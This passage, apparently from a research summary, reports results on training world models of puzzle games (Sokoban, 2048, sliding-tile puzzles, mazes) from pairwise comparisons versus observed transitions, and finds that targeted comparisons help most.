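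It took about a million comparisons to match the 1,000 transitions on the puzzle games Sokoban and 2048. On a sliding-tile puzzle, the million comparisons gave a far lower error than the transitions did (0.01 compared with 0.66), so the thousand-to-one ratio does not hold for every puzzle. Needing more comparisons than transitions would be expected, though, because an observed transition specifies the whole next state, while a comparison supplies at most one bit.

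Comparisons were much more useful for correcting a model that had already learned from direct observations, particularly when they targeted situations where the model was uncertain. In a 10-by-10 maze, the pretrained model predicted 87.6% of transitions correctly. Training on 1,600 comparisons from random starting points raised accuracy to 93.2%, and 1,600 targeted comparisons raised it to 97.2%. Targeting mattered even more in Sokoban, where 100,000 comparisons from random starting points made the pretrained model worse and 100,000 targeted ones improved it.
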